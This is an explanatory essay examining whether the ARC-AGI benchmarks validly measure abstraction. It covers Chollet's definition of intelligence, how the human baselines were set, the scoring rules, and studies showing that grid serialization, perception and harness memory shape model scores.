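# Is ARC-AGI a valid measure of abstraction?

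## What ARC-AGI asks for and what its scores are said to show

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, along with a paper explaining its purpose, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle, or task, shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system handles problems it could not prepare for, rather than how much it has already learned. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now maintains the series and runs yearly competitions on it.

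Until late 2024, AI systems did badly on these puzzles, which many people took as a sign that the systems could not abstract, that is, infer a general rule from particular cases. The best systems now solve nearly every task in the first two versions. How much either result tells us about abstraction depends on what the scores measure.

### One task, from demonstration to answer

ARC Prize's guide for competitors includes a task with two-by-two grids. Each colour is a digit in the data file, with 0 for an empty cell. In the first demonstration pair, the input has a single 1 in the top left corner and the output is all 1s. In the second, a single 4 in the bottom left corner becomes a grid of 4s. In the third, a single 6 in the same corner becomes a grid of 6s. The test input has a single 8 in the bottom right corner.

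Most people would say that the coloured cell spreads to fill the grid, so the answer is four 8s. Neither the colour 8 nor the bottom right corner appears in the demonstrations, so the solver has to see that colour and position can both vary. The first pair is needed to rule out "fill the grid with whatever is in the bottom left corner", which fits the other two pairs but would produce an empty grid on the test.

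Real tasks are larger. A grid can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten different values, and the median task has three demonstration pairs. In some of Chollet's examples, the solver completes a symmetrical pattern, cleans up a noisy picture, or extends a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle.

The solver must build the whole output grid, including its height and width, and get every cell right. The benchmark's data repository, *ARC AGI 2*, allows both people and machines two attempts at each test input. Chollet's original rules gave three, to allow for slips and slightly ambiguous tasks. If a task has more than one test input, the solver must get all of them right. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, with no partial credit.

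ARC Prize sorts the tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the public set, answers included, and use it to build and try out a system. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models that run only on their makers' servers. ARC Prize does not publish these tasks, but it has to send them to those servers, so they could leak. The private set is for the competition, where entrants submit software that runs offline. ARC Prize lists 800 public tasks for ARC-AGI-1 and 100 in each of the two withheld sets. For ARC-AGI-2, it lists 1,000 public training tasks, plus a public, a semi-private and a private set of 120 tasks each.

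### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's case for this design starts from a difference between people and machines. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, which is decent evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill isn't evidence of that ability, because its developers may have written the skill in by hand or trained the program on an enormous number of games. Chollet argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a program as much skill as they like.

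His definition of intelligence is therefore about learning. A system is intelligent to the extent that it acquires skill efficiently across some range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (the practice it had) and the generalization difficulty of the tasks (how far the test situations depart from the practice). The formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Leaving out the weights and averages, one task contributes roughly

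skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is high when the shortest program that fits the practice examples is of little use on the test cases. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that began with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition of intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that intelligence in the ordinary sense reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. That concession is enough for judging the benchmark, because the question is whether ARC-AGI measures this efficiency, whatever else intelligence may include.

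To compare people and machines fairly under this definition, a test has to hold prior knowledge roughly constant. Chollet borrowed a list of such knowledge from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology. According to the theory, humans have a few innate assumptions about objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and elementary geometry such as the difference between inside and outside. ARC tasks are meant to require only these assumptions, so they exclude words and learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled the list and that ARC may not capture it well.

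The restriction to core knowledge is also the first barrier against memorization, since a system with a vast library of facts should gain no advantage from it. The second is the small number of examples, because three pairs are too few for statistical learning that needs thousands. The third is that each task has its own rule and the scored tasks stay hidden. Hiding them is meant to stop developers from solving the tasks in advance, as well as to stop systems from memorizing them. In the 1960s T. G. Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy questions like those in IQ tests. In Chollet's view, the programmer had really solved the questions. ARC is supposed to measure "developer-aware generalization", which means coping with situations that are new to both the system and its developers. For the same reason, people wrote most of the tasks by hand. If one program had generated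 them all, anyone who worked out how it did so could solve the whole set.

Large language models fit awkwardly into this scheme because they come to the test with far more than core knowledge, and Chollet's 2019 guidelines state that systems with more extensive priors "should not be benchmarked using such a test." *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, states that prior knowledge and learned heuristics do not help with ARC-AGI-1. But the same paper describes how training can help a lot, even if no hidden task leaks. A developer has a model invent new ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, in a loop that can run to millions of tasks. Eventually the training covers the space of possible tasks so densely that the model has little left to work out when it meets a new one.

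The foundation believes that this has happened to both static versions, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, as in ARC's colour scheme, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The transcript is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training, but gives little indication of how much of its score came from that data.

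### Three versions and a steep climb

Chollet expected public competitions to expose shortcuts quickly, and the first one did. The winning entry in 2020 solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations to find programs that turned the demonstration inputs into their outputs. By the end of 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81%.

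ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses tasks that are harder to solve by blind search. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) identifies three kinds of task that AI systems struggled with: those where several rules interact, those where context decides how a rule applies, and those where a shape stands for something beyond its own pattern. The foundation tested the new tasks on people and matched the difficulty of the evaluation sets, so that a result on one should predict a result on another.

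In 2026, the foundation replaced static puzzles with turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3. The solver plays on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions or a stated goal, and has to discover by acting how the game works and what counts as winning, whereas earlier versions provided all the evidence at the start. The score depends on how many actions the solver takes compared with people.

On ARC-AGI-1, language models improved from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, still well below the score of the brute-force program from four years earlier. Scores then jumped in December 2024 with o3-preview, an early version of an OpenAI model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computing power. OpenAI had trained the model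 on three quarters of the public training set, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it was unclear how much the training had affected the score.

In May 2025, no leading model scored above 5% on ARC-AGI-2, while comparable models scored 20 to 50% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition, from a team at NVIDIA, scored 24.03% on the private set. The team relied heavily on synthetic tasks and on test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights using the demonstrations for the task it is solving. One year later, Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% on the private set, and four teams passed the foundation's target of 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, relays these results, which the foundation released on 4 December 2026.

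Commercial models' scores have risen just as far. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Ten entries in that table, from three companies, have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so its scores no longer distinguish the strongest systems.

None of these percentages measures efficiency, which was the point of Chollet's definition. A solved task counts the same whatever it cost, and ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview cost $26 a task in its cheaper setting and $4,560 in its more expensive one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Since the o3 test, ARC Prize has required a cost figure next to each score. Cost is a reasonable proxy for computation, but it leaves out the experience a model gained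 in training, which is the term in Chollet's formula that matters most for a language model.

### Two inferences from a score

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so inferring it from a set of answers requires an argument.

Chollet did not claim to have completed that argument in 2019, and he listed "Test validity is not established" among ARC's weaknesses. He was mainly concerned with whether success on ARC predicts success at other things, and he proposed large studies of human test-takers to find out. He called his claims about what an ARC solver could do "highly speculative" and said they might be wrong if ARC could be solved with unintelligent shortcuts.

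The foundation has since made a bolder claim. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) described ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark to have pinpointed the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". This claim depends on two inferences, that older models scored low because they lacked an ability and that o3-preview scored high because it had that ability. Either inference could be wrong even if the other is right.

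A low score shows weak abstraction only if nothing else kept the solver from the right answer. That is a strong assumption when marking is all-or-nothing. Suppose a solver always finds the rule but writes each cell correctly only 999 times in 1,000, with independent errors. On a grid of 90 cells, about the typical size, it would give a flawless answer 91% of the time. On a full grid of 900 cells, it would do so 41% of the time, or about 65% with a second attempt. It would therefore fail many large tasks without any fault in its abstraction. A language model may also have trouble perceiving the grid, because it often receives it as lines of digits and may lose track of the shapes before it starts looking for a rule.

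Inferring real generalization from a high score assumes that the solver found the intended rule, or one that generalizes equally well. The task with the spreading cell shows how this assumption can fail. The rule "fill the grid with the largest number in it" fits all three demonstrations and gives the correct test answer of four 8s. But it relies on the digits, which are arbitrary labels for colours. If the empty cells were relabelled as 9, the rule would fail even though the picture had not changed. A score cannot distinguish a solver that uses this rule from one that saw a colour spread.

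Now that scores on ARC-AGI-1 are close to the ceiling, their interpretation depends mostly on this second inference. *PotARCin* (2026) examines it directly, using ARC-AGI-1 to study whether a solver that produces the right grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems.

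## How well people do, and how the human baselines were set

The main evidence that ARC-AGI tasks have rules a solver can find is that people solve them. A model that fails a task most people solve is missing something, but its failure is much weaker evidence of that if most people fail too. In the ARC Prize Foundation's data, at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 task solved it. The foundation, which aims for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", reports that humans can solve 100% of both benchmarks, which is a stronger claim than its data support.

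### Online workers on ARC-AGI-1

For its first five years, ARC-AGI-1 had only a tentative human baseline. Two people had scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks, and people in a study of 40 training tasks had averaged 83.8%. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) covered all 800 public tasks, 400 from the training set and 400 from the harder evaluation set. The researchers, at New York University, recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most participants received five random tasks, so ten to twelve people tried each task. They had three attempts per task, as in Chollet's original rules, and after each attempt they learned only whether it was right. The journal Scientific Data later published the dataset as *A Comprehensive Behavioral Dataset for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025). It includes every step people took in building their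 answers.

People averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set. Many quit early, including 242 of the 946 in the evaluation group, and they may have been those who found the tasks hardest. The researchers therefore recalculated the averages, assuming first that the quitters would have failed every remaining task and then that they would have solved every one. This gives a range of 73.3% to 77.2% for the training set and 55.9% to 68.9% for the evaluation set.

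Models now get two attempts, and people averaged 60.2% on the evaluation set after two attempts. This slightly overstates how well people do compared with models, because the researchers used only the first test input when a task had several, whereas a model has to solve them all. The foundation also considers the public evaluation tasks easier than the private ones.

The same study found that 790 of the 800 tasks (98.8%) were solved by at least one person. This figure is a poor measure of how well any one person does. If ten people tried each task and each had a 36% chance of solving it, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.64^10, or about 1.2%. The group would then solve 98.8% of the tasks even though each member failed nearly two thirds of them. The real participants did much better than that, but their results varied widely. In the evaluation group, 33.8% of people solved every task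 they tried and 16.7% solved none.

LeGris and colleagues call the two quantities competence (whether a human can solve the task at all) and performance (how well people typically do in a given setting). They stress that performance depends on pay, time pressure and who takes part. The gap between humans and AI in 2024 looked very different depending on which quantity was used. The best system in the study's comparison, which had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs, solved 42.0% of the evaluation tasks in two attempts, 18 points behind the average participant and 56 points behind the pooled crowd.

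Many people who answered incorrectly seem to have worked out part of the rule. On the evaluation set, 73.5% of wrong submissions had the correct height and width, and across the study, wrong grids of the right size differed from the solution in about a fifth of their cells. But 9.2% of the errors were copies of a grid already on the screen, usually the test input, which looks more like giving up than applying a mistaken rule.

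People also recovered well from mistakes. Their average score on the evaluation set rose from 47.8% after one attempt to 60.2% after two, a proportional gain of about 26%, compared with 9% for the GPT-4o system. LeGris and colleagues take this as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. The comparison is not quite fair, because the GPT-4o system chose its guesses by a vote among programs it had already written, so its second guess was not a response to learning that the first was wrong. The models' wrong grids also differed from people's wrong grids by about a quarter of the cells on average. The researchers conclude that models and people make different kinds of error, but they don't report how much two people's wrong answers differ from each other, which makes the result hard to interpret.

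### The two-solver rule in ARC-AGI-2

The foundation ran its own human tests for ARC-AGI-2 between November 2024 and May 2025. In supervised 90-minute sessions, 407 people attempted 1,417 candidate tasks. They earned $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 per task solved. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC AGI 2*, a task remained eligible only if at least two people solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each task, so a task could remain eligible even if seven or eight of them failed.

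A third of the candidate tasks had several test inputs. Because the rule required people to solve only "one or more" of them, a person who solved one input out of two counted towards it. Models are scored more strictly. The claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is based on this rule. No participant solved or even saw the whole set, and the average person tried about 33 test inputs.

Several averages are in circulation, and they count different things.

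| Average | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 62% | All attempts on test inputs, including those for tasks the foundation later rejected |
| 66% | Attempts on test inputs, apparently only for the tasks it kept |
| 75% | Success rate by task for the tasks it kept, apparently including the easy training tasks |
| 60% | "Average human" on ARC Prize's website, without a clear statement of which tasks |
| 48–53% | A critic's estimate for the semi-private set |

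The 75% is probably too high for the evaluation tasks, because the foundation moved tasks that most people solved easily into the training set. A chart in the technical paper shows that an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. The critic divided this by the nine or ten people who usually tried each task, which gives a success rate of about 50%. This is the only estimate for the tasks that matter for the leaderboard, but the number of people who tried them is uncertain. The paper also reports that between two and ten people attempted each final task, and if fewer than nine tried the semi-private ones, the true rate is higher.

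All of these averages may understate what the participants could do. The foundation counted any task viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a task after a brief look counted as a failure. Paying people for each solution in a fixed session also encourages them to skip hard tasks.

Another weakness of the two-solver rule is that a very hard task can pass by luck. Suppose nine people independently try a task that each has a 1 in 9 chance of solving. The chance that nobody solves it is (8/9)⁹, or 34.6%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or 39.0%. That leaves a 26.4% chance that two or more people solve it, so about one in four such tasks would pass. The tasks that passed would also look easier than they are, because they would have 2.3 recorded solvers on average, while the expected number for a task this hard is one. A task that half of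 people can solve would pass 98% of the time.

The number of tasks that got in by luck depends on how many very hard candidates there were, and there seem to have been many. The same critic reads the chart as showing that more than 300 candidates failed the rule. The foundation's online summary of the tests, *ARC AGI 2*, describes the rejected tasks as a possible basis for an even harder benchmark.

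A low solve rate can mean that a task is difficult, or that its demonstrations fit several equally good rules and solvers have to guess which one the author meant. Only the first tests abstraction. The foundation has acknowledged that some tasks are ambiguous by design. Recent model scores largely resolve this concern. Unless the answers leaked, a system could not solve 95.8% of the semi-private tasks in two attempts if many of them had three or four equally good answers.

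The tests also produced some evidence about what the tasks measure. Participants reported their occupation, technical experience and skill at programming, mathematics and puzzles, and none of these was clearly related to their results. The foundation infers that the tasks draw on general problem-solving rather than specialized knowledge. The findings on occupation and programming fit that reading. It is more surprising that people who rated themselves good at puzzles did not do clearly better, though self-ratings are a poor substitute for scores on an established reasoning test. The large validity studies that Chollet proposed in 2019 would need such scores.

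### How ARC-AGI-3 turns human play into a score

In ARC-AGI-3, the human baseline is part of the score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, while the foundation's benchmark paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports 486 participants across 414 candidate games. Each person had one try at a game they had never seen, and staff prompted them to stop after about 20 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed all its levels. It excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through games with little effort.

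In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. ARC Prize made the private games, which are used for the official scores, harder for both people and AI, so people probably complete them less often.

ARC Prize calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each completed level it is

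level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where h is the human baseline for the level and a is the model's number of actions. If the baseline is 20 actions and an agent takes 40, the ratio is one half and the level score is 0.25, or 25%. An uncompleted level scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, and the total is the average over games. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes all but the last can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

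The foundation squares the ratio because it considers half marks too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. Squaring also makes trying every option a poor strategy. Later levels count more because they require what the player learned earlier, whereas a player can sometimes pass the first level by chance. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

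ARC Prize changed the baseline soon after the launch in March 2026. At first, h was the second-lowest number of actions among the people who played. Since April, it has been the median number for each level among the players who completed it, or the higher of the middle two if the number of players is even. One reason ARC Prize gave was that luck mattered too much. In at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the lowest action counts, and a baseline set by a very fast player penalized that choice too heavily. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15, so that very efficient play on some levels could make up for weaker play on others. The April edition of the paper still gives the old baseline in its scoring section and the new one in its section on human performance.

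Suppose ten people play a level and five complete it, in 14, 16, 20, 26 and 35 actions. Under the old rule, the baseline is 16, and an agent that takes 40 actions scores 16%. Under the new rule, the baseline is 20, and the same agent scores 25%. The score of the person who took 26 actions rises from 38% to 59%. ARC Prize put the overall effect of its changes at half a percentage point for both humans and AI, which seems low for people who complete levels.

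### What 100% stands for

The abstract of *ARC-AGI-3* contrasts humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems that scored below 1%. Critics objected at once that these percentages measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people completed, while the AI figure is an efficiency score that falls with each extra action. One critic estimated that an ordinary player who completes 60% of the levels, using 1.5 times the baseline's actions, would score about 27% under the original scoring rule (0.6 × (1 ÷ 1.5)²).

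The change to the median addressed only part of this complaint, because the baseline still leaves out everyone who failed the level. In the invented example, the five players who completed the level average 84% under the new rule, but all ten players average 42%. In the public game that two of 14 people finished, the "median" for the last level is the slower of those two.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The post is about how the harness affected the score of OpenAI's own model, which reached 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure and did not show its calculation. Still, 48% is plausible for a group that finished 42% of its games and earned partial credit on others. Chollet's reply, as reported in The Decoder's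 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, addressed the test settings, not the human average.

ARC Prize doesn't use the average person as its baseline because it defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, the relevant facts are whether people can do a task at all and how well they do it when they succeed. ARC Prize also points out that the testers were members of the public without special training. A median taken from successful players is a defensible baseline for judging progress towards general intelligence as ARC Prize defines it.

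The human baseline works less well as a threshold for abstraction. A score of 48% does not show that the average tester cannot abstract, and the same score would not show that a model cannot. This hardly mattered when the benchmark launched, because the best commercial model scored 0.37%, far below any estimate for people. It mattered by the summer, when a model at 38.3% could look far from human performance if compared with 100%, or fairly close if compared with 48%.

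Since September, the strongest model has been ahead of people on either reading. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a top score of 99.9% on the semi-private games, with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could complete the games.

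People are still more efficient in other ways. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. RHAE also does not account for the experience a person or model had before the game began.

### What people bring to the games

Action counts don't show how a player learned. Someone who pushes the same object five times may be testing an idea, carrying out a plan or repeating a mistake. To distinguish these cases, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public games in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. They compared 144 successful runs by 64 people with published runs by language models. The dataset includes no failed human runs, so it can't be used to calculate a human success rate.

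In half of the human runs, players described a game mechanism loosely, without its exact conditions or timing. One player noticed that an enemy was following the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how many moves behind it was. Models in three specially built harnesses described mechanisms this loosely in 14.3% of their successful runs, and their records also included exact coordinates and periods. People also explored without a definite hypothesis more often than the models did. Part of the difference may arise because the people spoke while the models wrote, and few people would recite coordinates aloud.

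The study also found that players drew analogies to things outside the game in 37 of the 144 human runs, although the games are assumed to need only core knowledge. One player took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the object behaved differently. The foundation tries to avoid similarities with existing games, but people evidently still bring years of experience with games and screens, on top of the assumptions about objects and space that Chollet wanted to hold constant. Liu and colleagues found that models draw on outside knowledge too, making such analogies in 26 of 119 successful runs, including comparisons to peg solitaire and the puzzle game Lights Out.

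## Tests that change how a puzzle is presented to the model

The people in these studies saw coloured pictures and could remember what they had just done. Language models usually get the grid as text, and in ARC-AGI-3 the harness (the software around the model) controls how much of its earlier thinking the model can still see. If a model's score rises a lot when only the presentation changes, some of its earlier failures were not failures to find the rule.

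### Turning a grid into a line

Serialization means writing a two-dimensional grid as a line of symbols, usually row by row. In a grid W cells wide, a cell's right-hand neighbour is then one place further along the line, but the cell directly below is W places away. A person looking at the picture sees a five-cell bar as one bar whether it is horizontal or vertical. When a grid 30 cells wide is serialized, the horizontal bar takes up five consecutive places, but the vertical bar stretches over 121, with 29 other cells between each of its cells and the next.

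Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tested GPT-4 on 50 of the easiest ARC-AGI-1 tasks, all of which an existing search program called ARGA could solve. GPT-4 solved 13 at best, and its score varied with how the grids were written. With the same prompt, it solved 5 tasks when the researchers wrote the cells as unseparated digits and 12 when they wrote them as colour words with commas.

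The researchers then made simple tasks in horizontal and vertical versions that differed only by a quarter turn, with 50 of each version for each type of task. On tasks that involved filling in cells, GPT-4 solved 46 of the horizontal versions and one of the vertical ones. On tasks that involved piling up objects, it solved 32 of the horizontal versions and none of the vertical ones.

Two further changes helped. The first shrank the puzzles to a single row, which removed vertical relations. GPT-4 solved 33 of 50 such tasks when an object had to move one cell, but only 12 when it had to move three, so layout was not its only difficulty. The second change used ARGA to find the objects in each grid and gave GPT-4 a list of them. GPT-4 then solved 23 of the 50 ARC tasks, and the gap between horizontal and vertical versions nearly disappeared, with 48 and 49 filling tasks solved. Its written reasoning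 was correct for 20 of the 23 tasks it solved from object lists, compared with only 3 of the 13 it had solved from text grids.

Besides repairing the layout, though, the object lists gave GPT-4 help with deciding what counts as an object, which is often part of the puzzle. ARGA can divide a grid into objects in several ways, and for each task the researchers used the one that ARGA selected as best for reaching the solution. Xu and colleagues describe the lists as help with the "Ability to Abstract". On all 400 training tasks, the lists raised the number GPT-4 solved only from 81 to 97.

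A second early test enlarged the grid without changing the objects. In December 2024, days after o3-preview's scores came out, Mikel Bober-Irizar (writing as anokas) took 39 tasks that OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini had solved and doubled every row and column. The pictures looked the same but had four times as many cells. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* reports that o1-mini solved 8 of the enlarged tasks.

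This doesn't show where o1-mini went wrong, because the answers were also four times as long. A rough calculation suggests that small slips could explain the whole drop. When o1-mini was retested on 57 tasks it had solved before, it solved these 39 again, or 68%. Suppose all the failures in the retest were independent slips in reading or writing single cells. With four times as many cells, the chance of a flawless answer would fall to 0.68⁴, or about 21%, which predicts about 8 solved tasks out of 39. The assumption is extreme, but it shows how a model could fail most of the enlarged tasks without being any worse at finding rules.

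The same post compares solve rates with grid size across models. Models before o3 struggled when a task's demonstration grids had more than about 512 cells in total, while o3 could handle up to about 4,096. Most tasks have around 1,000, so a model that gets past that size can suddenly solve a large part of the benchmark. In the human data that LeGris and colleagues collected, people did about as well on large tasks as on small ones, which suggests that larger grids don't simply have harder rules. anokas concludes that ARC-AGI-1 may have understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated the improvement in o3. If so, the improvement that the foundation interprets as the arrival of real reasoning came partly from a better ability to handle large grids.

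### Describing the pictures first

Early vision-language models, which take images as well as text, did even worse when the puzzles were shown as images, although images keep rows and columns intact. When Xu and colleagues gave ChatGPT pictures of their 50 easy tasks, it solved two.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate seeing from reasoning in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, a paper presented at the main computational linguistics conference in July 2026. In the first stage, a model describes each image in words without seeing the others, so the description can't contain hints about what the images have in common. In the second, a model gets the descriptions along with the images, infers the rule and answers. They compared this method with showing a model all the images at once and asking for the answer.

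The puzzles came from three sets. Mini-ARC shrinks the ARC format to five-by-five grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it, and has to sort new drawings into the two groups. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up.

| Puzzles | Model that answers | Model that describes | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
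| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | 22% | 82.5% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where GPT-4o's descriptions alone brought the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 most of the way to the 93% that GPT-4o scored on ACRE by itself. Each description covered a single image, so GPT-4o could not have passed on the rule.

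Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning for a sample of tasks and classified each failure by cause. They attributed about 80% of failures to perception and concluded that ARC-style benchmarks may exaggerate how badly models reason. The evidence for a perception problem is good, but it doesn't show that the models' reasoning was sound.

The way they counted errors can hide failures of reasoning. They attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so if a model misread the demonstrations and would also have missed the rule, only the perception failure was counted. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC tasks, descriptions cut GPT-4o's perception errors from 39 to 24, but failures to infer the rule rose from 4 to 9, and failures to apply it rose from 1 to 4. With descriptions, GPT-4o failed 13 of the 26 tasks it saw correctly, about the same rate as the 5 of 11 it failed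 without them.

The researchers attribute the gain from descriptions entirely to perception. But the extra stage also makes a model write at length before it answers, which can improve reasoning by itself, and they did not control for that. The models were old by the time the paper appeared, and none of the three datasets is ARC-AGI itself.

Failures on images also don't explain low official scores, because ARC Prize gives models the grids as arrays of numbers. The two formats can produce very different results. The Mini-ARC percentages correspond to 12 and 30 of its 149 tasks. Xu and colleagues had found that GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o, solved 35 of the 149 from text grids. They used different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-4o's trouble with pictures carried over to text.

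Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, compared the formats more directly. They took one grid from each of five ARC-AGI-2 tasks, presented it in four text formats and five image sizes, and asked a model, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe it. The model located isolated cells more exactly from text, though in one text format it placed a green cell one column too far to the right. It identified shapes better from images, but the results depended on resolution, because vision models divide an image into patches that may not line up with the cells. When the model had to carry out instructions, its grids were closer to the right answer with both text and images than with text alone. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much using both would raise a benchmark score.

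### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

In the interactive games, a model also has to keep track of what it has tried. At launch, models run in the official harness were told that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but the private reasoning they produced before replying did not carry over.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reviewed 160 replays by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. OpenAI later reviewed replays by its newer GPT-5.6 Sol and also saw the model dwell on each move and make little progress, but it traced much of the confusion to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time from a record of its actions and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so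 the history could hold at most 42 frames.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes older context. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI didn't publish a score for each change alone, so their separate effects are unknown. These scores shouldn't be compared directly with the model's official score of 7.8%, which comes from the harder semi-private games. The Decoder made a similar mistake when it compared the 38.3% with the official score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 30.2%.

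Under its testing policy, ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result, one from a standard harness and one from a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses the model maker's own memory features, such as retained reasoning.

According to ARC Prize's full results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting. With the provider adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with private reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, Astra did better with private reasoning off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%), perhaps because a model without private reasoning reasons more in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

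The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. In games that Astra solved under both conditions, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

The pattern has persisted with newer models. The table combines the September scores with the December 2026 figures that Faisal reports.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
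| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (apparently) |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't name the harness, but the page's scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their scores with the adapter. The harness changes the order of the models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in one column and trails it slightly in the other. Gemini 4 Argon is 31 points behind Fable with the standard harness and almost level with it in the other column.

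### The case for a generic harness

ARC Prize kept its harness bare because a harness can contain the kind of preparation that the benchmark is meant to exclude. To demonstrate this, the foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. More sophisticated harnesses can include strategies that their builders worked out from the games, so the score partly measures the builders' intelligence.

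The foundation also tested this by hiring researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then running the harnesses on the whole public set. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but that the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, and that neither perception of the frames nor the interface format was holding models back.

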